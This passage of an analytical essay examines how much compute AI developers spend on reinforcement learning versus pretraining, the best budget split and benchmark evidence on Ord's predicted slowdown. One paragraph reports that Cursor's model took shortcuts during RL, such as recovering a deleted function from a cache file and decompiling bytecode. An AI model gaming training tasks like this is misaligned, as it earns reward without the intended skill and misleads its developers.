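| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | 20 times Composer 1 | over 100%, counting all post-training | Cursor's statement |

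Such estimates can be rough. For Phi-4-reasoning, Microsoft ran 90 RL steps with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts per problem. Epoch AI assumed 10,000 tokens per attempt, roughly the middle of a chart in Microsoft's report, which gives about 460 million tokens in total. Even if the assumed length is far off, RL used only a tiny fraction of the compute used for pretraining. However, Microsoft, like Nvidia, had first trained its model on reasoning text from another model (OpenAI's o3-mini in Microsoft's case), so neither run shows how much RL a frontier developer needs.

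The two DeepSeek figures differ by a factor of five, partly because they describe different models, and R1 went through more stages of RL than R1-Zero. They also use different units. Epoch AI compares FLOP, while Khatri and colleagues compare GPU-hours, which measure how long DeepSeek used its chips.

The choice of unit makes the gap harder to explain. Chips do less arithmetic per hour in RL than in pretraining, because generating attempts one token at a time leaves much of their capacity idle. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining runs at 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed, and RL at 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. RL's share should therefore be smaller in FLOP than in GPU-hours, but in the DeepSeek estimates it is larger.

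DeepSeek's H800 chips have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the 100,000 GPU-hours of R1-Zero's RL could provide at most 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, well below Epoch AI's estimate. If the chips ran at 1% to 20% of their peak, the RL used between 4 × 10^21 and 7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.1% to 2.4% of pretraining compute.

Token counts also indicate that the 20% figure is probably much too high. Epoch AI's estimate assumes that DeepSeek generated about 2 trillion tokens during RL. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would have produced only about 210 billion tokens even if every attempt had reached the maximum length. R1's additional stages would have had to generate more than eight times that many to make up the difference. Nvidia's RL run used 40% more GPU-hours than R1-Zero's, but Epoch AI's estimates make it several times smaller than R1's in FLOP.

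OpenAI has disclosed only the tenfold increase from o1 to o3, so the share of its training compute that went to RL is unknown. xAI said it used ten times as much RL compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Ord describes a chart from the Grok 4 launch video that shows about equal compute for RL and pretraining, and Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* repeats the company's claim that it ran RL "at pretraining scale". If Grok 3 and Grok 4 used the same amount of pretraining compute, Grok 3's RL compute was about 10% of that amount, and the tenfold increase raised total training compute by about 80%.

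These claims come from marketing material, and Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. It is also unclear whether the chart measures FLOP or GPU-hours. If it measures GPU-hours, and RL ran at 10% of peak speed while pretraining ran at 25%, then RL would have used 40% as many FLOP as pretraining. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million GPU-hours and cost $490 million to train. Half of those GPU-hours would still be more than a thousand times what DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

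Cursor gives firmer evidence that a developer has used more compute for RL than for pretraining. It increased RL compute twentyfold from Composer 1, using the same pretrained model, and says that post-training used more compute than pretraining. If nearly all of the post-training compute was RL, Composer 1's RL compute was at least 5% of its pretraining compute, and the twentyfold increase at least roughly doubled total training compute. Cursor reports that coding ability kept rising as it added RL, most of all on difficult tasks, but it measured this on an internal benchmark, so outsiders cannot compare the rate of improvement with that of OpenAI's models.

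Cursor's share rose further in Composer 2.5, released in May 2026 and built on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. Cursor says that 85% of the model's compute went into additional training and RL, but that figure includes continued pretraining on code, so RL's own share could be much lower.

A developer that starts from another company's open model does not pay for the original pretraining, so a tenfold increase in RL can raise its total training cost almost tenfold from the beginning. But it also has no reason to limit RL to save money for pretraining. Composer 2.5's high RL share is therefore weak evidence of how a company that pays for both stages should divide its budget. Cursor will soon pay for both stages. According to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*, it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

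### How long cheap increases could last

In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected fast progress partly because RL budgets were still small. In a passage quoted by Epoch AI, he wrote that "spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains". He added that companies were working quickly to raise this spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Going from $1 million to $1 billion takes three tenfold increases, which a company that already spends $1 billion on training can afford.

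Josh You of Epoch AI expected RL to reach the scale of the largest training runs within perhaps a year, after which its growth would have to slow to that of training compute as a whole. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 with ten times the training compute. At that rate, RL compute would grow 1,000-fold in a year, while the total compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold, so the gap would shrink by a factor of 250 a year. The largest runs used more than 10^26 FLOP, about 170 times his figure for R1, so a developer starting from R1's level would close the gap in about 11 months.

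If R1-Zero's actual compute is a better starting point, the gap was between 1,400-fold and 28,000-fold, and closing it would take 16 to 22 months. Even a large error in the starting point would delay convergence by less than a year because RL compute was growing so fast. Convergence would come sooner if o1, and especially o3, used more RL compute than R1, which they might have.

RL compute grows much more slowly once RL's share of training compute stops rising. If total compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase in RL compute then takes 20 months instead of four. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount of capability, the yearly gain from scaling RL compute falls to a fifth of what it was. Better data or algorithms could keep progress going, and a shortage of suitable problems could end the rapid growth even sooner.

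Ord reached a similar view after xAI's announcement. In October 2025, he thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to parity and could perhaps increase RL compute tenfold once more, but that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". In the abstract of his November paper, he wrote that further increases as large as those so far would soon be "impractical".

Amodei's forecast and Ord's are compatible. Amodei described a "crossover point" at which a new method could make big gains because it was early on its scaling curve. He was writing about the next few increases in RL compute, while Ord and You were asking what would happen after those increases ran out. The forecasts would conflict only if Amodei expected gains to continue at the same pace after RL had become a large part of training, and he does not claim that in the passage.

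Parity with pretraining is not a strict limit on RL, because the final training run is only part of what a developer spends on research. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 at about $5 billion, of which roughly $500 million went to the final runs of released models. If all of those runs had been at parity, ten times as much RL would have raised their cost to $2.75 billion and the total to $7.25 billion, an increase of 45%. Another tenfold increase would have raised the total to about $30 billion. Developers therefore have room for about one tenfold increase in RL beyond parity, provided that spending on experiments does not have to grow as well. Josh You thought it might have to, because developers may need many parallel experiments to find out which problems and rewards work.

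### Dividing a fixed budget

Parity is a convenient landmark, but it has no special status as a target. The best division of a training budget depends on the slopes. Let P be pretraining compute, R be RL compute and C be the fixed total:

capability = a log P + b log R, with P + R = C

The slopes a and b give the gain from each order of magnitude of compute in the two stages. At the best split, as with the chess models, one more FLOP adds the same amount in either stage. This means that a/P = b/R, so

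R / P = b / a

If RL's slope is a third of pretraining's, as Ord's estimate implies, then R should be a third of P, which gives RL 25% of the budget. RL's share is this large despite the lower slope because, under a logarithmic law, the first units of compute in a stage add the most capability.

The same rule gives each stage's share of spending even when a FLOP costs more in one stage than in the other. If an RL FLOP costs 2.5 times as much as a pretraining FLOP because the chips are less busy, the developer should still spend 25% of its money on RL, though that money buys fewer FLOP. GPU-hours closely track cost, so the best share of GPU-hours is also 25%, whatever the utilisation.

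Substituting the best P and R into the first formula gives

capability = (a + b) log C + constant

So if a developer increases both pretraining and RL compute tenfold, capability rises by a + b, where a is pretraining's slope and b is RL's. With b = a/3, this is 1.33a, a third more than increasing pretraining alone would add.

A developer can miss the best share by a wide margin and need only a little more compute. The table shows how much more total compute a developer needs to match the best split, assuming b = a/3.

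| RL's share of total training compute | Compute needed to match the best split |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.2x |
| 1% | 1.8x |
| 10% | 1.1x |
| 25% | 1x |
| 50% | 1.14x |
| 85% | 2.5x |

Raising RL from 0.1% to 25% of a fixed budget helps as much as tripling the budget, but a developer can do this only once. Much of what looked like fast RL scaling may have come from correcting a very unbalanced budget. The table also shows why xAI's even split between pretraining and RL is weak evidence about the slopes. If the best share is 25%, a developer at 50% wastes only about an eighth of its compute, and it could easily miss this because nobody can measure a and b precisely.

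Once RL compute matches pretraining compute, scaling up RL alone becomes a poor use of compute. A tenfold increase in RL compute from that point multiplies total compute by 5.5 and yields a gain of b, or 0.33a. Multiplying the compute for both stages by 5.5 would use the same total and yield (a + b) log₁₀ 5.5, or 0.99a, which is three times as much.

That alternative works only while additional pretraining remains useful. One commenter on Ord's essay guessed that natural text would run out at around 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP of pretraining. Suppose a developer at the best split reaches that limit, then multiplies its total budget by ten and puts all the additional compute into RL. RL rises from 1 unit to 37 while pretraining stays at 3, which adds 0.52a, or 39% of the usual gain. The next tenfold increase adds 0.34a, and each one after that adds almost exactly b, a quarter of the usual gain.

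Ord's pessimism therefore depends on both RL's shallow slope and his view that pretraining had stalled. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, describes such a stall at OpenAI. It claims that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training and more RL compute accounted for all of its gains over 18 months. The claim about the gains is too strong, since better data and algorithms may also have contributed. SemiAnalysis also says that OpenAI has since solved its pretraining problems, so the pause may have reflected difficulties at one company rather than a shortage of text.

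### Why the best share might drift

The commenter disagreed that the best split between pretraining and RL would stay constant. They argued that if one stage scales worse than the other, the best split should keep shifting in one direction as budgets grow, until nearly all compute goes to one stage. They also argued that adding an RL stage that scales more slowly would not speed up scaling beyond what pretraining achieves alone.

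Both claims are wrong if the slopes against the logarithm of compute are constant. The best ratio is then b/a for every budget, and the combined slope is a + b. Under other laws, the best ratio can change as the budget grows, and the direction of that change depends on how the gains from the two stages combine.

Suppose first that pretraining and RL are two ways of producing the same kind of ability:

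capability = A × P^α + B × R^β

Here α and β are between 0 and 1, and β, the exponent for RL, is smaller than α. The optimal amount of RL compute then grows in proportion to P^((1 − α)/(1 − β)), which is more slowly than P, so pretraining's share of compute increases as budgets rise.

Now suppose that each stage removes errors that the other cannot:

errors = A / P^α + B / R^β

The best amount of RL grows in proportion to P^((1 + α)/(1 + β)), which is faster than P. RL's smaller exponent now increases its share because the errors RL removes shrink more slowly and eventually make up most of the total. The table uses α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, with RL's share starting at 25%.

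| How the gains combine | RL's best share after 1,000 times as much pretraining |
|---|---|
| Two sources of the same ability | 7% |
| Constant slopes in log compute | 25% |
| Separate kinds of error | 54% |

The commenter's claim about speed fits the first row, where pretraining eventually uses nearly all the compute. In every row, the shares change gradually. The commenter thought the relevant range was 10^26 to 10^29 FLOP of total compute, a factor of 1,000. Over a range that size, RL still uses a noticeable share of the compute, even when that share is falling towards zero.

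The slopes could also depend on each other. In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, more pretraining made the RL curve steeper. A simple version of this adds a product term:

capability = a log P + b log R + c log P log R

The best ratio is then

R / P = (b + c log P) / (a + c log R)

The ratio is close to b/a when budgets are small, because a and b dominate, and it approaches 1 as budgets grow and the terms with c take over. RL's share therefore rises from 25% towards a limit of 50%, so this kind of interaction shifts the share without pushing it towards 0% or 100%.

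Shen and colleagues measured such a rise in their 20-million-parameter model, where RL's share in the best runs went from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. At small budgets, starting RL earlier did not make up for the weaker base model. Once the base model was good enough, further pretraining brought smaller gains and RL became the better use of compute. There is also some evidence of such an interaction between pretraining and RL in a large coding model. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush says that a lower loss after continued pretraining led to better performance after RL.

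Adding a third stage, supervised fine-tuning, between pretraining and RL can reverse the trend. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) models all three stages mathematically. In pretraining, a simple network learns which features of its data matter. A second network then uses those features to make a series of yes-or-no decisions. In supervised fine-tuning, the second network gets a label for every decision, but some labels are wrong. In RL, it gets a reward only if every decision is correct.

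If a series has six decisions and the model gets each one right 50% of the time, only one attempt in 64 earns a reward, so RL makes almost no progress at first. At 90% accuracy, more than half of attempts earn one. Supervised fine-tuning shortens this early period, and doing more of it also improves the performance RL eventually reaches. When Patel and colleagues optimised all three stages together, pretraining always received the largest share. As the total budget grew, RL's share rose and then fell. Less reliable labels raised RL's share because they made supervised training less useful.

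These networks have a single layer each, and the model leaves out the cost of obtaining labels, which for difficult tasks can mean paying experts. It still shows that RL's best share can rise over one range of budgets and fall over another. It doesn't follow from the chess results that RL's share will keep growing in language models, or from the simple derivation that it will stay at 25%. How the share changes depends on whether the stages substitute for each other, whether better pretraining steepens the RL curve, and what other training can do the same job.

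### Skills that only RL can teach

The formulas treat capability as a single quantity, but some skills may be impossible to learn by pretraining on existing text. People rarely write down every action in a long software project, including each failed command and how they responded to it. A model that attempts tasks requiring hundreds of tool calls can learn things from its attempts that it cannot learn from finished code. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on such tasks, and each attempt could be hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

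The commenter used this point to argue for a much larger share of RL. Even if 5% were the best share for abilities that both stages can improve, a developer might spend 70% on RL because the abilities that only RL can teach are more valuable. Let d be the additional value that these abilities gain from each order of magnitude of RL compute. The best ratio becomes

R / P = (b + d) / a

For 70% to be the right share of the budget for RL, b + d has to be 2.33a. With b = a/3, d must be 2a. Each order of magnitude of RL would then have to add twice as much value through these skills alone as an order of magnitude of pretraining adds across everything it improves. That is possible for a company that sells a coding agent, but it is a much stronger assumption for a general-purpose model. It also ignores how much RL relies on pretraining for its first successes.

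Developers are willing to pay for such skills. Barber and Denain cite a report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on RL environments, which are sets of tasks with the software needed to attempt them and check the results. This money would pay for making the tasks, not for the compute to train on them.

If each new skill requires its own tasks and a roughly fixed amount of training, RL's returns need not be logarithmic, because ten times as much compute could teach ten times as many skills. But a developer would probably start with the most valuable skills, so later ones would add less. Skills that transfer to other tasks would reduce the need for separate training.

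This kind of growth requires a steady supply of good tasks. Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems during RL, so Cursor selected and created harder ones as training went on. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type of task, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model being trained has to rebuild it and pass the original tests. The model sometimes took shortcuts. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an interface. Compute used on such attempts can raise the reward without teaching the intended skill, and Cursor needed monitoring tools to find the shortcuts.

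## The predicted slowdown compared with measured progress

In October 2025, Ord expected that another tenfold increase in RL compute would give developers perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5. After that, he thought, RL would become too expensive to scale much further, and developers would have to rely on longer reasoning. He therefore predicted that growth in compute would add less to progress than before, and that the best results would cost more each time a model was used.

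He predicted that AI progress would slow, not stop. In the discussion of his essay, he allowed that a new way of scaling or a breakthrough in RL could restore the earlier pace, and he treated automated AI research and a collapse in funding as separate questions. In a related discussion, he defined scaling as "just adding more GPUs". More efficient pretraining can keep improving models at the same scale, and he does not count that against his view. A year of fast progress therefore contradicts his forecast only if growth in compute caused it.

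Ord also estimated that pretraining's contribution to progress had roughly halved compared with the years before GPT-4. He thought that annual growth in the compute used to pretrain leading models had fallen from more than tenfold to less than threefold. He also thought each tenfold increase had become less useful, possibly because developers had already used all the books and had mostly lower-quality text left.

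### Scores since the forecast

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows no slowdown so far. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026 and found that scores rose by 14 points a year. The table compares several models with that line. The intervals show the range in which Epoch AI would expect the next record-setting model to score with 90% probability.

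| Model | Date | Score | Trend | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 150.1 | 147.4 to 153.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 | 152.3 to 158.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | 157.2 to 164.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165.3 | 162.0 to 170.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by 11 November 2026 | 174 | 168.0 | 164.5 to 174.1 |

Epoch AI fitted the line to the first three models, so only the last two test it. Lee reports GPT-6 Astra's score in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and Epoch AI's page on the model lists 167. The record therefore rose by 15 or 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report Claude Fable 5.2's score in *The Epoch Brief*. With that score included, the rate since GPT-5 is at least 19 points a year.

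Differences of a point mean little, because Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results arrive. Lee puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, while its score in the data behind the trend line is 161.1. Epoch AI has also changed how it calculates the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Fable 5.2 is about six points above the line, a much larger gap, but it is a single model and still just inside the interval.

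If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, steady progress over time requires compute to grow at a constant percentage rate. RL compute probably did not, because its growth had to slow as it approached the amount used for pretraining. If RL compute had been the main source of gains throughout, progress should have slowed too. Either leading developers could still increase RL compute cheaply in 2026, or RL compute mattered less than it seemed, or something else made up for its slower growth.

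The earlier history does not settle which. Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models rises only 6 points a year. The line for reasoning models started almost 5 points above it in September 2024, when the first such models appeared, and has been more than twice as steep since. A single switch to longer answers would explain the jump but not two years of faster growth. However, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and says only that it "roughly coincides" with reasoning models and RL.

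Automated research is another possible source of the gains. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that METR investigated Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI systems doing research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Public scores are consistent with the estimated speedup. Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at least 24 a year from there to Fable 5.2. Part of the later gain was catching up, since Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind GPT-5.

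### OpenAI's models on one base

A better test of RL would hold the base model fixed. SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, but it gives no source and OpenAI has not confirmed the claim. If the claim is true, the index scores show how much OpenAI gained without a new base model.

| Model | Release | Score | Gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
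| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 13.9 | 23.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 3.3 | 9.6 |

OpenAI gained more than 24 points in 19 months, so it could still get much more out of the base model when o1 came out. But more than half of the gain came with o1, which introduced long reasoning, and by 2025 the pace had fallen well below 14 points a year. Ord's argument implies roughly this pattern for a developer that can improve only what comes after pretraining.

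The later differences are less certain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, so the gain from o3 to GPT-5 could have been anywhere from 5 to 15 points a year. The fast pace from GPT-4o to o1 is clearer, because even if GPT-4o was at the top of its interval and o1 at the bottom, OpenAI gained 17 points a year between them.

Only the step from o1 to o3 has a known increase in training compute, and it added 4.4 points for ten times the compute. GPT-4.5 offers a rough comparison for pretraining. Ord, citing Epoch AI's estimates, puts its training compute at about ten times GPT-4's, and it scored 11.4 points higher. By this comparison, a tenfold increase in RL compute added 38% as many points as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which is close to Ord's one third.

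That agreement is weak evidence, because both gains partly reflect other improvements. GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4, and OpenAI presumably had better data and algorithms by then. o3 reasoned for longer and was trained with tools. If longer reasoning produced most of the 4.4 points, RL's slope would be much shallower than the comparison suggests, and pretraining's slope would also be shallower if better data produced most of GPT-4.5's gain.

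Even if every model in the table had the same base model, the sequence would not isolate the effect of RL compute. From one model to the next, OpenAI could have changed the training problems, the algorithm, the supervised examples and the length of reasoning, or continued pretraining GPT-4o on newer text. SemiAnalysis itself says that OpenAI feeds data from its post-training programs into mid-training, so a model could benefit from an earlier model's RL without receiving more RL of its own.

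### New base models in 2026

OpenAI has since published figures that bear on the claim of a shared base. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) gives the log-perplexity, or prediction loss, of 13 base models on held-out code from the company's own codebase. The loss is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the newest models. A loss of 0.91 means that a model gives the actual next token a probability of about 40% (as a geometric average), and 0.76 means 47%.

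The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference on the plot between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. This similarity supports SemiAnalysis's broader point that OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came mostly from post-training and reasoning. It does not prove that GPT-5.2 used GPT-4o's base, because two different base models can have the same loss.

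In the same plot, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, but GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 on the index and GPT-4.5 only 137.6. The 21-point difference must come mainly from factors the loss does not measure, including RL, other post-training and long reasoning. OpenAI notes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering a model's perplexity. The comparison can't separate the effect of RL from that of inference, and the loss is measured only on code.

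In 2026, base models began to improve faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's pace on the index also recovered, from about 10 points a year in late 2025 to about 17 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

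Better pretraining may therefore have hidden a slowdown in RL. Ord had left open whether pretraining would recover, describing "at least a temporary slump" that might be permanent. But in his October essay he said flatly that pretraining had stalled, and he treated longer reasoning as the only remaining way to scale compute. Later figures show that this was too pessimistic, at least for OpenAI. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, argues that pretraining had kept improving while RL got most of the attention.

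Whether the recovery contradicts Ord's main claim depends on what caused it. Ord uses an exponent of −0.05 for pretraining, which implies that lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 with unchanged methods would take (0.91 / 0.76)^20, or about 37, times as much compute. A developer could plausibly have added that much since GPT-4, but better methods could instead account for much of the improvement. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, without saying how much each contributed. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help show how much of the recovery came from added compute.

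Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer divides code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and the average loss per token rises even when the model is equally good. That could hide progress between the two models, but it would not explain a fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. The held-out dataset is also small, which makes small differences less reliable.

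### Cheaper tasks and a more expensive frontier

Ord's prediction about costs seems to conflict with how quickly AI is becoming cheaper. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In its example, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million in December.

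The number of tokens fell by a factor of almost nine, but GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three. At that rate, the cost would fall by a factor of about five in a full year, which is the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Developers can cut costs by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one or by teaching a model to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Better software and chips also make each token cheaper.

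This evidence shows that the price of a given result falls over time, but not that the newest results are getting cheaper, and those are the ones Ord expects to cost more. His analysis of METR's tasks used models that were the best available when they were released, and Epoch AI objects that this leaves out how cheap the same abilities become later.

Both trends can hold because they track different tasks. In this invented example, each task becomes ten times cheaper every year, and each year's hardest achievable task costs 30 times as much as the previous year's hardest task, with both costs measured at the same date.

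| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | $100 | $10 | $1 |
| Task B | not yet possible | $300 | $30 |
| Task C | not yet possible | not yet possible | $900 |

Reading along a row, costs fall tenfold a year, as in Epoch AI's most optimistic case. Reading down the diagonal, the cost of the newest capability triples each year. In general, the frontier becomes more expensive whenever the extra cost of harder tasks grows faster than efficiency:

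yearly change in frontier cost = extra cost of the harder task / yearly efficiency gain

Here that is 30 / 10 = 3. Someone who always wants the best model pays more every year, while someone with a fixed task pays less. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example of a fixed task, an AI might first be able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. After two years of the fastest price reductions, the same task would cost $500. At the slower rate of 5x a year, it would still cost $2,000.

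Epoch AI says the fall in costs could slow because a model may need some minimum size to work well as an agent, and small models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle. These small models also tend to do especially well on benchmarks, so the measured savings may exceed what users save in practice.

### Whether users will pay for longer runs

Higher frontier costs would slow progress only if too few customers would pay them. Ord argued that developers cannot spread inference costs over more users, so a 100-fold increase in compute per query requires customers who will pay about 100 times as much per query, unless efficiency improves.

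He applied this to consumers, many of whom pay about $1 a day. If a gain the size of a GPT generation takes 1,000 times as much inference, the price would rise to $1,000 a day. He thought most people would pay at most about $10 a day in the near future, which is more per year than the price of a computer and a phone. If AI became as important to them as a car, they might pay $30 a day.

By this reasoning, consumer prices could rise tenfold once, and after that inference could grow only as fast as efficiency improved. Ord put that improvement at half an order of magnitude a year, so the remaining factor of 100 would take four years. If costs instead fall 5x to 10x a year, it would take two to three years. Epoch AI's rate includes savings from shorter reasoning and smaller models as well as cheaper tokens, so it is the better guide to when people can afford a given level of capability.

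The commenter who had proposed the Grok 4 test expected willingness to pay to rise without much difficulty, because RL allows models to complete longer tasks, which are worth more. An agent that goes from doing an hour's work for $5 to a day's work for $80 costs 16 times as much per use, but it is still much cheaper than a person who would charge $40 for the hour and $320 for the day. The commenter expected inference to keep costing less than human labour, based on a 2022 analysis that they thought they should probably revisit.

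Ord accepted that some industrial uses, such as coding, might support prices 100 or 1,000 times higher, though he was sceptical. So the disagreement is partly about which customers matter. A company that saves a day of an engineer's time can pay for a long run out of the savings, while a person asking for advice gets a somewhat better answer but no new income to pay for it. Developers could fund expensive frontier models with revenue from businesses while consumers wait for the price to fall.

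### Implications for timelines

On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024. The table shows how long another 20 points would take at different rates.

| Pace | Points a year | Time to gain 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since September 2025 | 24 | 10 months |
| Trend for reasoning models | 14 | 17 months |
| Halfway back to the earlier trend | 10 | 24 months |
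| Trend for non-reasoning models | 6 | 40 months |

If Ord is right about compute and research does not make up the difference, progress should gradually slow towards the rates in the lower rows. Even with a full return to the earlier trend, the next 20 points would take a little over twice as long as at the current trend. That delay would matter a great deal for plans that depend on a particular year, but progress would still be rapid by most standards.

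Timelines could also stay short even if Ord is right about RL. In that case, the gains of 2026 came largely from better pretraining methods and from AI systems doing research, and the pace of progress depends on whether both continue. OpenAI thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. It infers this partly from mathematics, where its models started producing groundbreaking results after it upgraded to one with a loss of about 0.76. Pretraining research relies more on experiments, which take compute and time, so it may not advance in the same way.

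In Epoch AI's more optimistic view of RL, better algorithms and training tasks have already steepened the curve since o3, and the trend of 14 points a year could continue for longer without a new source of progress. Compute supply would still set a limit after parity. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to AI computing capacity double every nine months. If RL compute grew at that rate, each tenfold increase would take two and a half years.

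All of these readings use benchmark scores, which may exaggerate how useful models have become. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's results had predicted. Benchmarks and RL training both favour tasks with clear, checkable answers, so the index could stay on trend while less tidy work takes considerably longer to automate.
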